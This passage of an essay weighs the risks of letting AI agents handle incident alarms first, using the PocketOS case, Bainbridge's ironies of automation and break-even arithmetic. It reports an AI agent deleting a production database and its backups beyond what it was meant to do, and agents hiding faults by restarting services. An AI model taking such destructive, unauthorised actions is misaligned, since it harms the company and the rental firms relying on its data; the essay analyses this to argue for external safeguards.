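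The best reply is that owners don't have to rely on the agent's judgment. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane saying that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway's interface did not require confirmation before the deletion. A program outside the model that blocked deletions would have saved the database, whether or not the agent recognized that the situation was beyond its ability.

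Such a program would still let through a permitted restart based on a wrong diagnosis. A reader commenting on Hochstein's post describes simple scripts that restart a service whenever it goes down, which hides the cause of the failure. The reader expects companies to use agents the same way, and managers to be proud of their uptime while the underlying faults build up. An agent used this way would have no reason to call a human, because every alarm clears.

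### Failed repairs can be undone

An agent can undo many changes to settings and try again, but only if the earlier state still exists somewhere. PocketOS had stored its backups on the volume that the agent deleted, and its most recent other restore point was months old. The token also had much broader permissions than its intended use required. Techzine reports that the company's customers dealt with missing bookings for hours and that rebuilding the data took some manual work.

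Separate backups and narrower tokens would have made this mistake much less serious, so the premise can be true of a well-prepared system. AWS's DevOps Agent avoids the problem by refusing deletions even with approval. But backups can't reverse effects outside the company's systems. For example, a trading firm can't simply take back orders that other people have filled. A commenter in the same thread mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm where attempted repairs made a failure much worse and recovery soon became impossible.

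The reader who raised Knight Capital also argued, reasonably, that a fast agent might recover from some failures of this kind where people would be too slow. People make harmful repairs too, so it is fairer to compare an agent with a tired engineer who has just woken up than with a responder who makes no mistakes. The reader still worried that the failures agents couldn't handle would become more harmful and harder to understand.

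### Humans can still take over

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this premise in a paper on what she called the ironies of automation. As Kalache (2026) explains it in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, automation takes over the routine work that gives people practice, but leaves them responsible for new and abnormal situations. They therefore get harder cases and have less experience to draw on. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more skill and training than before, although a company might expect them to need less.

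Suppose 20 engineers share 1,000 incidents a year, of which 950 are routine and 50 are novel. Each engineer handles about one incident a week, and only two or three a year are novel. If an agent took all the routine incidents, each engineer would handle only the novel ones, which would come up about once every five months.

Sylvain Kalache, who used to keep LinkedIn's services running, predicts that the average time to resolve incidents will fall while complex ones take much longer. If he is right, a company that watches only its average will think things are improving. For example, if 950 routine incidents each took half an hour less and 50 novel ones each took nine hours more, the average would still fall.

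The argument is plausible, but Kalache gives no measurements of how quickly engineers lose their skills or how much that slows them down. Engineers also already face novel incidents, and an agent that supplies the evidence and tests the obvious explanations may save them more time than they lose through lack of practice. Whether it does depends on the quality of the hand-over, which would be poor in Hochstein's scenario because the agent's own changes would have become part of the problem.

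### Drills and incidents reserved for people

Kalache wants engineers to practise in simulators, as pilots do. Engine failures in flight are so rare that a commercial pilot may never experience one outside a simulator, but US rules require airline captains to have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, with scenarios such as an engine failing during take-off. Kalache cites TransAsia Airways Flight 235 as a warning. One of its two engines stopped providing thrust shortly after take-off, and the crew misidentified the problem. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows why correct diagnosis under pressure matters, but it is weaker evidence for simulators, since airline crews already train in them.

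Rootly, where Kalache works, offers an incident response simulator with its partner Uptime Labs. An engineer takes charge of a simulated outage at an online shop, investigates with monitoring tools, and answers messages from language models playing the chief executive and customer support. Kalache says the simulator feels real, but he reports no results showing that engineers who use it restore real services faster.

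A company could also reserve some real incidents for people. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control as well as simulation, and routine incidents during working hours would provide it with little extra staff time. Suppose the agent saves half an hour of staff time on each routine incident. Giving one in ten back to the engineers, or 95 a year, would add 47.5 hours of work. The practice would make up for that time if it saved 57 minutes on each of the 50 novel incidents. Whether it would save that much is unknown, but a company could find out by giving drills or reserved incidents to a randomly chosen half of its engineers for a year, then timing everyone on the same unfamiliar faults in a test system.

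The agent could still investigate a reserved incident but withhold its findings until the engineer had finished. This would give the engineer practice and the company a fair test of the agent. If customers were losing service, the engineer could ask to see the findings early.

### How much novel incidents can cost before the savings disappear

Even if some premises fail in some incidents, sending alarms to an agent first could still save time overall. With the same 1,000 incidents, saving half an hour on each routine one gives

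$$950 \times 0.5 = 475 \text{ hours}$$

If the arrangement makes each of the 50 novel incidents take 9.5 more staff hours, the saving is gone:

$$50 \times 9.5 = 475 \text{ hours}$$

In general, if a share $f$ of incidents is novel and the agent saves $s$ hours on each of the others, the extra time per novel incident that cancels the saving is

$$c = s \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

| Share of incidents that are novel | Hours saved on routine incidents | Extra hours per novel incident that cancel the saving |
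|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 450 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 375 | 1.5 |

The last row uses the share of new cause categories at the Microsoft email service. An agent won't necessarily do badly on every new category, but the table shows how much the answer depends on an estimate that few companies have made carefully.

The 9.5 hours is also an average over all the novel incidents, including those that go well. If the agent does no harm in 45 of them, the saving disappears once the other five take an extra 95 hours each. Twelve engineers working for eight hours use 96, so five incidents a year like the one Hochstein describes, each needing a group of that size, would erase the saving.

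Counting only staff hours also leaves out the effect on customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that an outage on 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the 475 hours saved are worth $95,000. Whatever its cause, the outage would have cost Amazon $600,000, more than six times as much, if the company lost $5 of profit on each lost order. Some shoppers presumably ordered later, so the true loss may be smaller.

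Counting the effect on customers can also strengthen the case for using the agent, because customers benefit whenever it shortens a routine outage. The break-even point wouldn't change if the half-hour and the 9.5 hours measured the length of outages and every minute of disruption did the same harm. But novel incidents may well affect more customers or do more damage. If a minute of a novel outage does five times as much harm as a minute of a routine one, an extra 1.9 hours per novel incident is enough to cancel the benefit.

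Lost data is harder to price by the minute. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that after the deletion at PocketOS, some of the rental companies that use its software could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. The agent was supposed to save PocketOS's programmers time, but much of the harm from its mistake fell on these companies, which had no say in what it was allowed to do.
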